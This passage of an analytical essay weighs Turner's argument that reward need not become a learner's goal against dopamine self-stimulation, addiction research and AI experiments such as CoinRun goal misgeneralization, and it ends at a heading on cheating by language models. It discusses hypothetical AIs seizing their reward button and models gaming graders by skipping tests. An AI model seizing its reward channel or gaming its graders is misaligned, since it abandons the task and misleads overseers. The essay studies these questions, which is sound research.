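By 2026, critic-free training was well established. *What and When to Distill* (2026) lists GRPO and three other methods that researchers adopted to avoid the computing resources a critic requires. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 learned partly by distillation, in which a student model writes text and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for every possible next token. This method doesn't depend on a reward number. It gives the student thousands of numbers per token where GRPO would give one, although the teacher may itself have learned from reward.

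Long tasks have revived interest in critics. An agent may search the web or edit code for hours before it succeeds or fails, and a single final score is a very crude guide. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes new RL algorithms for long tasks. *T1* (2026) returns to PPO for its main training run on long tasks in a computer terminal, using a critic that had some separate training first. In *FOCUS* (2026), a critic with TD-style errors beat GRPO on legal reasoning, web research and finding the relevant code in a program. It beat the best competing method by 7.2 percentage points on one web-research test. The method makes extra attempts at the points where they should improve the critic most, but the comparison gave every method the same limit on generated text.

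Critics can still be inaccurate. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested an ordinary PPO critic on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Far from the end of a task, the critic was barely above chance at picking the better of two actions. An agent most needs a critic at that point, because the final score comes so much later. *ProAct* (2026) avoids the problem by estimating values from sampled outcomes. TD-style critics have returned in research and in at least one large training run, but they haven't replaced critic-free methods. These reports don't show which algorithms OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use in their leading models.

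### What carries over from the brain

The general idea that carries over best is that a learner can improve by comparing an outcome with what it expected. GRPO does this, but it treats a whole answer as a single unit, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a trial. It therefore lacks the error at an earlier cue, which set TD learning apart in the monkey recordings. So the success of DeepSeek-R1-Zero supports learning from reward, but gives little support to TD learning, the particular algorithm that researchers matched to dopamine.

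If the standard theory of dopamine is right, learned critics are an interesting test of the validation argument, which holds that engineers should work harder on a disappointing algorithm if the brain relies on it. If critics become the usual way to train agents on long tasks, that advice will have been right. The argument would deserve only limited credit, though, because engineers already had a good reason to want a critic, since a single score gives little information about hours of work.

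The argument that reward shapes values without becoming the thing valued depends less on the comparison with dopamine. Researchers have to infer from recordings and stimulation what signal changes a monkey's brain, whereas developers wrote the update rule that changes a language model and can read it. The policy-gradient formula is therefore much better evidence than dopamine about what reward does to a model's parameters during training, though it doesn't specify what goals the trained model will have.

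## Does the finding show that reward shapes values rather than becoming their object?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, argues that a capable learner trained on reward won't necessarily end up pursuing reward, though many people expect it to. His argument is about AI, but he also uses people as evidence, because they seem to learn from reward and yet mostly want other things.

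### A robot, some rubbish and a button

Turner imagines an AI that learns to pick up rubbish. A person presses a button each time the AI puts some in a bin, and each press makes the AI more likely to do the same in similar situations. While it works, the AI's network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training builds on that. Suppose the AI later works out that the button presses change it, and considers pressing the button without the person. Turner asks why it would, since this would make it more likely to press the button again, and its training has given it no interest in that.

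The word "reward" makes this harder to see because it suggests something the recipient enjoys. Turner proposes "cognition-updater" instead. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The rubbish collector would qualify if it reliably chose to press the button and leave the rubbish on the floor rather than bin the rubbish with the button disconnected. Because the definition depends on the agent's choices, an agent can be a reward optimizer even if its network contains no explicit representation of reward.

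The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reward makes an agent more likely to repeat the rewarded act, by strengthening whatever computation produced it.
2. That computation need not represent reward or include any desire for it.
3. Nothing else in the training process is bound to add such a desire.
4. So an agent trained on reward doesn't automatically pursue reward.

Turner also predicts that reward probably won't be the main aim of agents trained by deep RL, a stronger claim that these premises don't establish.

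In November 2022 he corrected the first premise, writing that in policy-gradient methods reward doesn't always reinforce the computation that came before it. The gradient depends on which parameters could be changed to make the act more likely, and those parameters may have contributed little to the act the first time. Training can therefore build something new in the network. The conclusion still holds, because the new part need not involve reward either, but it becomes harder to predict what training will build.

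Turner uses pizza to illustrate an exception to the second premise. When someone eats a slice with friends, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "The pizza shop is nearby". If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought too, and the person would have come to care more about reward. What a learner comes to want therefore depends partly on what it was already thinking about.

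### Doesn't training select for reward-seekers?

Critics of the third premise point out that training favours whatever scores well, and an agent that aims directly at reward should score best. Turner answers that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people aim to do that. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for pursuing reward, pursuing the goal and pursuing red things.

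These aims stop being equivalent when the reward is imperfect. Suppose the person checks each room from the doorway, so they also press the button when the rubbish is under the rug. Out of 100 rooms, the AI has time to bin the rubbish in 90 and can only hide it in the other 10. An AI that wants rubbish in bins gets 90 presses, and one that wants presses gets 100. In the discussion below Turner's essay, Lukas Finnveden argued that an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will reward. Steven Byrnes replied that training doesn't always produce the higher-scoring policy, because other features of the training method can favour a different one.

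An AI that wanted rooms to look tidy from the doorway would also get 100 presses, without any interest in the button. But wanting tidy rooms wouldn't help it write a poem. Turner concedes that if training covers many kinds of task, a computation specialised for one task gets reinforcement only from that task, while thoughts about reward could get it from all of them. He adds that such training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded tasks.

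Another argument for reward-seekers comes from theorems which guarantee that certain RL algorithms will find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that the theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent does. If they applied to people, he says, everyone would end up crossing the world for cocaine. An act that never happens earns no reward, so a policy-gradient update can't reinforce it directly. If the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button on each attempt, the chance that it presses it at all in 100,000 attempts is

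1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

A single press could still make the AI more likely to press again, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI understands what pressing it would do. He expects that an AI that wants rubbish put away will then avoid the button, because pressing it would change what the AI wants and leave rubbish on the floor.

Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict how training will change it can also predict its future reward, and would pursue it. This assumes that the agent chooses by predicted reward, which is the point in dispute. Daniel Filan's stronger objection is that training in a complicated environment also rewards trying new things in case they turn out to be good, and the button is a new thing. Turner thinks agents would learn to avoid experiments that might change their values for the worse, just as he is curious about maths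 but not about a life of crime. That seems plausible for an agent that has already survived some bad experiments.

### Human values as the product of reward

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises an essay in which Turner and Quintin Pope applied similar reasoning to people. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile activates a person's reward system, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. The person gradually acquires a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. This shard favours spending time with friends.

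The theory assumes that most of the brain's circuits, including those of the cortex, start out largely untrained, without detailed instructions from the genes. It also assumes that the brain then builds a model of the world by self-supervised learning, and that simple inborn circuits produce reward signals that reinforce some of the brain's activity. Pope and Turner think human values mostly result from this process.

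Proponents of shard theory give the example of a small child who drinks juice from a pouch. An inborn circuit responds to the sugar, but the child's model of the world includes juice pouches and not reward circuits, so the child comes to want juice. As an adult, the same person might consider having the reward circuit stimulated directly. Their learned desire for juice, or "juice shard", counts against this plan, because someone who spent the day being stimulated would drink less juice.

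Zhong and colleagues' results in mice support the second assumption for vision, and Steinberg and colleagues' results with artificial dopamine bursts support the third. Pope and Turner take no position on which RL algorithm the brain uses, so replacing TD learning with ANCCR as the best account of dopamine would not undermine their theory. For the same reason, the match between dopamine activity and TD learning adds little support for their theory.

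The first assumption is the most doubtful. One objection is that political attitudes are partly heritable, although genes presumably don't encode specific opinions, such as views on taxation. Turner answers that genes could affect how well or how fast particular brain regions learn, and so influence values without specifying them. This is possible, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

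A more serious objection is that people's fear of death and their hopes for their children don't look like the products of reward alone. If other processes produced those values, people are a poor example of what reward does to a learner. Byrnes replies that the brain's inborn reward is complicated, with parts for things like hunger, sex and friendship, and that it strongly affects what people end up wanting. He may be right, but that would make people less comparable to an AI with a single reward button.

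Pope and Turner say the theory can explain why people help a drowning child in front of them more readily than a distant one, because most of their rewarding experiences of helping were face to face. If tall sunflowers made people timid, the theory couldn't explain it, because no ordinary experience would have rewarded timidity near sunflowers. These explanations come after the fact, though, and Pope and Turner acknowledge that results from a pigeon experiment seem to contradict their account of why people stick with failing plans.

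### The critic has to predict reward

A reward prediction error requires a prediction of reward, so something in the learner must represent future reward. The critic does this in an actor-critic system, and the D1 neurons of the striatum may do it in the brain. This looks like a problem for the second premise.

Turner replies that predicting reward is different from being motivated by it. He says he can roughly predict his own brain's reward signals, but that doesn't make him a reward optimizer. The reply works well for PPO, where the critic's estimates affect training and the policy chooses the actions. It works less well for brains, where the values an animal has learned may also guide its choices directly.

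Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who has worked on dopamine, thinks people do optimise for reward, but badly, by imagining a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging how rewarding each seems. For example, someone might refuse to enter a machine that simulates a perfect life because they can so easily imagine the distress of the family they would leave behind.

The refusal can also be read Turner's way, because there are two ways to plan with learned values. The rubbish collector could imagine an outcome and ask its current critic to score the scene, or it could predict how many button presses the outcome would bring:

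| Imagined outcome | Score from the current critic | Predicted presses |
|---|---|---|
| Rubbish in the bin, button disconnected | 1 | 0 |
| Rubbish on the floor, AI pressing the button | 0 | 100 |

After learning from the same button presses, an AI that plans by the critic's score puts the rubbish in the bin, while one that plans by predicted presses tries to get to the button. The person who refuses the machine seems to plan in something like the first way, since they judge that their family's distress is bad by their current values, whatever signals the machine would later produce.

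The critic's scores in the table apply only if it learned to value rubbish in bins. If its inputs during training also showed the button going down, it might have learned to value that instead.

### When a planner guesses what the reward means

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced planner would face this ambiguity about its own goal. If people send a large reward to show they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". It would then have a reason to take control of the reward.

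Suppose the rubbish collector starts out 90 percent sure that binned rubbish is what counts and 10 percent sure that button presses are. Every press in training follows a binned item, so both hypotheses fit the data perfectly, and after a thousand presses the AI is no more or less sure of either. Now suppose it could press the button itself 100 times in the time it takes to bin one item. Binning the item scores 1 on either hypothesis, because a press follows it. Pressing the button scores 0 if rubbish is what counts and 100 if presses are, so its expected score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. A planner that maximises its expected score would therefore press the button, even though it thinks presses probably don't count.

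Cohen and colleagues say their argument holds given a few assumptions, and discuss ways to avoid the problem, such as agents that imitate people or avoid risk. In an article for The Decoder, they wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans explicitly to maximise reward, would seize its reward, but he doubts that real systems trained by RL come to resemble it.

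The writer Gwern Branwen argues that they can, because model-free training can produce a planner inside the network. In his example, a network that has learned to choose left because left is rewarded keeps choosing left after the reward moves, until further training changes it. A network that also receives a record of its past rewards switches after perhaps five failures without any change to its parameters, as Wang and colleagues' simulated network does.

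Gwern's example shows that a policy-gradient method can produce a network that uses reward to guide its choices. The example depends on the network receiving the reward as input, which doesn't happen in all training. The game also has no task apart from getting the reward, so it can't show what such a network would do if it could get the reward without doing the task. Gwern also says that AlphaZero's search would converge on the true reward if it ran for long enough, while Turner says that most of AlphaZero's power comes from learned evaluations. But AlphaZero has the same limitation as the game, because its search covers only moves on the board, where it can't get the reward without winning.

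### A job description, not a motive

Turner says that many RL researchers and textbooks confuse what training is for with what the trained agent wants. He quotes a standard textbook's definition of RL as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal".

Filan answers that such statements are correct. Maximising reward is the job that designers give the agent, because it is easier to choose a reward that stands for the desired result than to write down how to achieve it. Turner also quotes a paper on animal conditioning, in which Filan thinks "rewards" means things like cheese and water, which animals plainly want. The definition describes the aim of the training method, just as a breeder aims to produce greyhounds that win prize money while the greyhounds chase the lure. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, suggested distinguishing what the RL algorithm optimises from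 what the resulting policy optimises.

Others said the point was already known. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk said they had made it in a paper with colleagues three years earlier, and Eric Drexler had written in 2019 that rewards guide training and aren't sources of value to the agent. Turner replied that researchers often accept the distinction when asked and then forget it. He said that at a workshop, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, presented reward-maximising agents as the expected result of RL and was incredulous when Turner disagreed.

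Turner also misjudged "Reward is enough". He first called its thesis plainly wrong, but after rereading the paper he decided he had misunderstood part of it and provisionally withdrew the comment. Silver and colleagues hypothesize that an animal's abilities help it get reward, which can be true of a squirrel that wants only nuts.

### What Turner conceded

In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. He had already granted in the original version that agents would probably care about reward to some extent, as a secondary value, and that some people care about it strongly. He also thought that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Pleasure isn't the same as a dopamine signal, but this choice makes people look less like learners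 who want only what reward taught them to want.

Turner made his most important concession in 2025, about language models. In his 2022 essay, he had asked why an AI would think about reward early in training any more than about the colour of the walls. He wrote in 2025 that he hadn't understood then that a model could pick up such thoughts from text before RL began. He now says that training on human feedback may well reinforce them, and that experiments will have to settle the question.

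Gwern argues that the essay's scope excludes both people and today's language models, which he says do optimise for reward. Excluding language models seems too strong. Policy-gradient methods are still the usual way to do large-scale RL on these models, so the essay's account of the update applies to them. But the starting point has changed, because a network trained on text about rewards, tests and graders already has related concepts that the update can strengthen.

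Olli Järviniemi, who ranked Turner's essay among the best of its year, later withdrew his review and then reinstated it with a clarification. He still thinks it is useful to say that trained models aren't reward-seekers by definition, but he also thinks that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely and that the essay is compatible with this. Turner still considers it the most important thing he wrote in 2022, though he wishes he had put its lessons more plainly.

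### Reward as evidence

The discussion so far has treated reward as either something that changes the learner or something the learner pursues. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) suggests that in people it is evidence about what is worth pursuing. In his view, the mind tries to estimate a hidden quantity that he calls basic value, and reward signals help it do so.

He compares this to vision. Light on the retina changes a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. Similarly, the pleasant taste of a doughnut raises a person's estimate of its value. Reading that it contains 600 calories can lower the estimate without another bite. A manufactured reward signal would be like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know what causes it.

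The learning rule can stay the same. If o is the observed signal, the error becomes

δ = o + γV(next) − V(now).

Suppose a meal has a basic value of 2 and nothing of value follows it. If the signal is 1 half the time and 3 the other half, the learned value settles around 2, which is correct. If sugar adds 3 to every signal, the learned value settles around 5, and more meals won't correct it. De Font-Reaulx gives a similar example, in which healthy eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar.

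The proposal explains how a learner could treat its reward as important without wanting the signal for its own sake. He concludes that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't manufacture its own reward, because that would mean deliberately misleading itself about its goal. But this holds only if the agent already believes that basic value lies outside the signal. Cohen and colleagues' planner also treats reward as evidence about its goal, and it seizes the button because the evidence can't rule out that the button is the goal.

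De Font-Reaulx doesn't think basic value has to exist in the world. A man who spends his life pursuing holiness can have an understandable psychology even if nothing is holy. This view avoids a difficult philosophical commitment, but it leaves open what makes one signal misleading and another accurate.

### The same errors with different aims

Suppose three AIs learn to put rubbish in bins, and each button press counts as a reward of 1. They have come to want different things, but their prediction errors are identical:

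| What the AI wants | Error at the first press | Error at a press after long training | Error if the press doesn't come | Choice between the button and the rubbish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish in bins | 1 | 0 | −1 | Rubbish |
| Button presses | 1 | 0 | −1 | Button |
| Whatever presses are evidence of | 1 | 0 | −1 | Depends on what it thinks they show |

Schultz's monkeys are in the same position as these AIs. Their dopamine responses fit a monkey that wants juice, but they also fit one that would give up juice for the dopamine burst, a choice the monkeys never had in these tasks.

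The recordings count against the assumption that a learner must want the signal that trains it, because a monkey can learn from dopamine without knowing that it has any. This is enough to support Turner's conclusion that reward doesn't automatically become the goal, but not his prediction that it probably won't become the main goal. That prediction depends on what the learner can represent, how it plans, and whether it ever gains access to the signal. Monkeys are an especially poor guide to what language models can represent, because the models may have been trained on thousands of descriptions of reinforcement learning before they receive their first reward.

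## When do animals and people pursue the reward signal itself?

Researchers have given other animals something close to a choice that Schultz's monkeys never faced, between juice and a burst of dopamine. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats pressed a lever to send a weak electric current into parts of their own brains. Some rats pressed it hundreds of times an hour, although it gave them no food or drink. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, writes that people would also stimulate themselves this way, even when it meant giving up many other rewards.

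These cases seem to count against Turner's thesis that a learner trained on reward doesn't automatically pursue it. Many people, though, know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and never take it, which supports the thesis.

### Pressing a lever for dopamine

An electrode excites all the nerve fibres near its tip, so Olds and Milner couldn't tell which neurons made the stimulation rewarding. Later researchers got a clue from experiments with drugs. *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act to Boost Pursuit* reports that some rats spent much more time working for weak stimulation when on cocaine, which raises dopamine. This may be because the lever's movement had often accompanied strong stimulation and had become rewarding itself.

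Optogenetics allowed a cleaner test by activating only the dopamine neurons. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that untrained mice readily learned to press a lever for this stimulation alone. Mice that press for food slow down as they fill up, but these mice didn't. When the researchers changed the number of presses needed for each stimulation, the mice adjusted their rate of pressing to match. Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014), in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, report that mice quickly pressed less once the lever stopped delivering stimulation, so they weren't just repeating an ingrained movement.

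Monkeys also respond to the dopamine signal. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, monkeys chose between two cues that predicted the same juice, one of which also predicted stimulation of their dopamine neurons. The monkeys came to value the cue paired with stimulation more. Because they got the juice either way, the experiment didn't test whether they would give up juice for stimulation.

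On the standard theory, dopamine carries the TD error δ, so the laser adds to the error without changing the reward r. The mice were therefore pursuing the signal that changes the learner, which Turner calls the "cognition-updater", more than reward in the RL sense. They didn't need any idea of dopamine to do this. If a mouse bumps the lever by accident, the burst that follows makes another press more likely. Turner says reward works this way, but here it strengthens a behaviour that produces more of the signal. He allows for this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he compares keeping an AI away from its reward button to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib.

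### Through an electric shock

A mouse in a bare box might press a lever for stimulation it barely wants, because it has little else to do. Adding punishment tests how strongly the mouse wants the stimulation. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, mice poked their noses into a hole to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. Then, for an hour a day over three days, every third stimulation came with a half-second shock to the feet. The mice fell into two groups, one that soon gave up most of the stimulation and one that kept seeking it despite the shocks.

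The two groups had been willing to work about equally hard for a stimulation when there was no shock. So the persistent mice weren't simply the ones that would work hardest for it, although the groups had behaved differently in other ways during training.

Vincent Pascoli and colleagues had found a similar division in earlier experiments, and in 2018 they proposed a cause. In the mice that persisted, connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, to the upper part of the striatum had become stronger. When the researchers strengthened these connections in mice that had given up, those mice began pressing despite the shocks. Weakening the connections in persistent mice had the opposite effect. On this account, dopamine stimulation teaches every mouse to press, but only some undergo a further brain change that makes them unable or unwilling to stop.

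### A drug whose value never settles

Many addictive drugs raise dopamine through their chemistry, whether or not anything has gone better than expected. In 2004, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what this would do to a TD learner. He added a term D for the extra dopamine and didn't let the error fall below it:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, or D if that is larger

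Suppose a light always comes before a dose of a drug. As in the earlier example with juice, let the reward be 1, γ = 1 and the learning rate 0.5. Let D be 0.2.

| Dose | V(light) before | 1 − V(light) + 0.2 | Error used for learning | V(light) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
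| 5 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 10.65 | −9.45 | 0.2 | 10.75 |

The value of the light stopped rising at 1 with juice, but with the drug the error never falls below 0.2, so every dose adds at least 0.1 to the value. By the hundredth dose, the learner expects more than ten times the drug's natural reward, and receiving less than it expects does not lower the value.

The value grows without limit in this model only because the error has a minimum, which means the brain cannot cancel the drug's dopamine however large its prediction becomes. If the drug just added 0.2 to each error, the value would settle at 1.2, where 1 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0, and the drug would act like a slightly larger reward. Redish thought truly unlimited growth "highly unlikely", because the brain adapts to drugs. In another simulation he made dopamine 1 percent less effective with each dose, which kept the values finite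 but gave similar behaviour.

In the model, an addict can still choose another reward over the drug if it is large enough, but it has to get larger as the doses add up. This fits evidence that people choose cocaine less often when they are offered more money instead, and Redish suggests it may explain why rewarding people with vouchers for staying off drugs works only partly. In his simulations, a rise in cost also reduced drug-taking less than it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards.

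### The blocking test

Experimenters could test the model with Kamin's blocking effect, in which an animal that already expects a reward learns little about an added cue because the prediction error is zero. The model predicts no blocking with a drug that always produces an error, because the animal should still learn about the added cue.

In 2007, Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler tested this in rats with cocaine and found blocking. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) also found results that didn't fit the model. In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, they trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under the model, every dose adds value, so the rats should have come to value the remaining lever more.

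Cocaine may have been a poor choice of drug. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, point out that cocaine slows the removal of dopamine and tends to reduce the firing of the neurons that release it, whereas nicotine increases those neurons' bursts of firing. They tested 134 rats with either food or nicotine. Afterwards the rats could press a lever that turned on the second cue. A rat that had learned nothing about that cue should have pressed this lever about half the time.

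| Reward | Share of presses if the first cue had not predicted the reward | Share if it had |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 69% | 59% |
| Nicotine | 55% | 57% |

The rats that got food showed blocking, and those that got nicotine didn't. But neither nicotine group pressed the lever reliably more than half the time. Blocking means failing to learn something that a comparison group learns, and the nicotine comparison group hadn't learned it either.

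Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven nicotine rats that had responded most to the first cue. These rats chose the lever for the second cue 74 percent of the time, down from 91 percent for the first, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Eight comparable food rats showed a significant drop, from 92 to 66 percent. In his 2021 chapter, Redish says the high responders behaved "exactly as predicted" by his model. That overstates the evidence, because a real drop could easily fail to reach significance in a group of seven rats.

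The model did better with its prediction that dopamine rises twice in trained animals, at the cue and again at the drug. Experimenters have seen both rises, but later work found them in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, which a model with a single error signal doesn't explain.

The original model therefore doesn't describe what drugs do to every animal. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) attribute addiction to several faults in how a brain makes decisions. One person may overvalue the drug, another may act from habit, and a third may wrongly believe that smoking will make him attractive. Habit can't be the whole explanation, because someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs has to plan.

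In *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, Keramati and Gutkin (2012) keep the idea that the drug's value is inflated, but only at the lower, habitual levels of decision-making. At the higher levels, the person can still judge that the drug isn't worth it. This would explain why some addicts keep taking a drug that they say has little value.

### Wanting without liking

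An animal that works for something presumably wants it but may not enjoy it. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separated wanting from enjoyment by watching the faces of rats, which show recognisable expressions of pleasure and disgust at tastes. Drugs that changed the rats' dopamine affected how much a reward drove behaviour but did not change their expressions, while drugs that acted on the brain's opioid system did change them. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine gives things "incentive salience", a pull that makes an animal seek them, and that pleasure depends on other signals.

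People can report pleasure directly, and in brain stimulation studies that Robert Heath published in 1963, they didn't always work hardest for the stimulation they found most pleasant. Redish's first paper places TD learning closer to wanting than to liking, because a learned value guides choices. Dopamine is needed to learn that value but isn't the wanting itself.

A mouse that accepts shocks to get dopamine may therefore get very little pleasure from it, and the same could be true of an addict. Holton and Berridge (2014) retell a story from William James about an alcoholic who said he would walk in front of a constantly firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. They add that James may have made up the quotation. The story also exaggerates what most addicts do, since drug use generally falls when the price rises.

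The claim that addicts don't endorse what they do is harder to defend. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* suggests that a reminder of the drug can briefly revive the judgement that it is worth taking, which the person held when they used it by choice. An addict might then sincerely reject the drug in the morning, approve of taking it in the evening when it is in their hand, and regret it the next day.

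Turner defines a reward optimizer by what it reliably chooses. A persistent mouse and an addict who has given up everything else both come close to meeting this definition, whether or not they enjoy the drug or approve of taking it. But an agent's choices can depend on the test. Rats will press a lever more times for a dose of cocaine than for a drink sweetened with saccharin, but when Serge Ahmed's laboratory offered the same rats both at once, most chose saccharin. The few rats that choose cocaine in this kind of test are the ones that will also cross an electrified floor to get it.

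### People who stay away from drugs

Turner thinks people usually turn down direct stimulation of their reward systems because they have learned to care about other things, and refusing drugs looks like the same kind of choice.

But a person who wanted nothing except reward could also refuse. *Smoking cessation among people with mental illness* gives the chance of becoming dependent on a drug after trying it at least once as 32 percent for tobacco, 23 percent for heroin, 17 percent for cocaine and 15 percent for alcohol. Suppose, with invented rewards, that a first dose of cocaine is worth 10 and that dependence costs 1 a day for the next year. For someone with a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the expected cost is

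0.17 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99³⁶⁵) ≈ 0.17 × 96.5 ≈ 16.4.

The expected loss is more than 10, so the person refuses in order to get more reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected loss is only about 1.5, so the same person would accept. Redish reports that addicts tend to discount the future unusually steeply.

People are also less consistent than this formula implies. They value a reward r at something closer to r/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k measures their impatience. For example, a person with a k of 1 per day might choose between a cigarette worth 4 and a health benefit worth 10 that comes four days later. Ten days beforehand, the cigarette is worth 4/11 ≈ 0.36 and the benefit 10/15 ≈ 0.67, so the person resolves not to smoke. With the cigarette in hand, the values are 4 and 10/5 = 2, so the person smokes. Someone who knows this about themselves has a good reason not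 to keep cigarettes in the house, even if they care only about reward.

People might also refuse cocaine because they have never tried it. A model-free learner that has never taken cocaine has no stored value for it, and reading that cocaine is rewarding doesn't produce the kind of dopamine burst that taking it does. This explanation fits Turner's account, in which reward changes a learner only after it arrives. But if it is right, these people's refusal is little evidence of what they would want after trying cocaine.

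People who have tried the drug are better evidence. If 17 percent of them become dependent, the other 83 percent do not, even though the drug has had at least one chance to change what they want. That supports Turner, but some people avoid dependence only because they don't take the drug often enough, and others may get little reinforcement from it in the first place. PsyPost's *Study with ‘never-smokers’ sheds light on the earliest stages of nicotine dependence* (2015) describes an experiment in which researchers gave nicotine to 18 adults who had never smoked. Some were far more vulnerable to its reinforcing effect than others.

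People may value reward as one thing among several, as Turner acknowledges. Someone who turns down cocaine for their children's sake could still want it, and might accept it if the children were grown up.

A drug with no risks, side effects or lost time would help to separate these explanations:

| Why the person refuses cocaine | Would they take the harmless drug? |
|---|---|
| They expect it to cost them reward later | Yes |
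| They have never had the experience | Perhaps not at first, but more readily after trying it |
| They value reward among other things | Yes, if it didn't interfere with the others |
| They don't value reward at all | They would have no reason to |

Nobody can run this experiment, and asking people what they would do isn't a good substitute, because it is hard to imagine a drug like cocaine without also imagining what cocaine does to people's lives.

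Turner can fairly conclude that a creature can learn from reward all its life, know how to get much more of it, and still not make reward its main aim. His best evidence is the people who try a drug and then leave it alone. Their example doesn't show that such a creature is indifferent to reward, or that it would keep its other aims after using a drug regularly.

His critics can fairly conclude that direct access to the reward signal is dangerous even for a learner with no prior interest in it. The mice had always wanted food, water and company, and they learned to work for dopamine because a lever was available and easy to press. Neither the mice nor the people who become addicted needed to understand their own reward systems, so not having thought about reward during training does little to protect a learner once it gets direct access to the signal. Some of the mice stopped when the shocks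 began, though, so easy access doesn't always lead to compulsion.

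## What do experiments show about whether AI systems pursue reward?

Developers decide what earns an AI system reward, so they can give it a clearer choice between reward and the outcomes that used to earn it than mice or people have faced. A system that pursues reward should choose the reward. Turner's rubbish collector, for example, would press the button and leave the rubbish on the floor.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward as specified while failing the task. It isn't enough to show that a model pursues reward, because reinforcement alone can produce it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a 2026 post by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. Skipping tests may have raised the model's score in training and then become a habit.

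*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its work, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker may never cheat, since doing the task properly is often the surest way to a good score.

To find out what a model is aiming at, researchers have to set the grader against someone else. Suppose a coding model learns what its grader and its user each think of skipping tests:

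| What guides the model | Grader rewards skipping, user objects | Grader penalises skipping, user wants it |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of skipping | Skips | Skips |
| The grader's approval | Skips | Doesn't skip |
| The user's wishes | Doesn't skip | Skips |

Either situation alone would leave two of these models looking the same.

### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known early experiment is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin gave a reward of 10 and was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

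An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the changed levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The 3.63-point difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin in a random location in just 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent could learn to find coins anywhere if its training coins were spread over the last fifth of the level.

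In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, but when the researchers later made them plentiful, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing and collecting them delayed its reward.

These results support the view that reward shaped a habit, or at least a goal other than reward, because the agent ran past the coin even though the reward was still there. But the agent saw only the screen and never had a chance to get the reward without the coin. An agent that wanted reward and expected to find it at the right-hand end would have run the same way. The experiment shows that training on a reward doesn't determine what the agent will aim at, but it provides little evidence about learners that know what a reward is.

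### Cheating in language models

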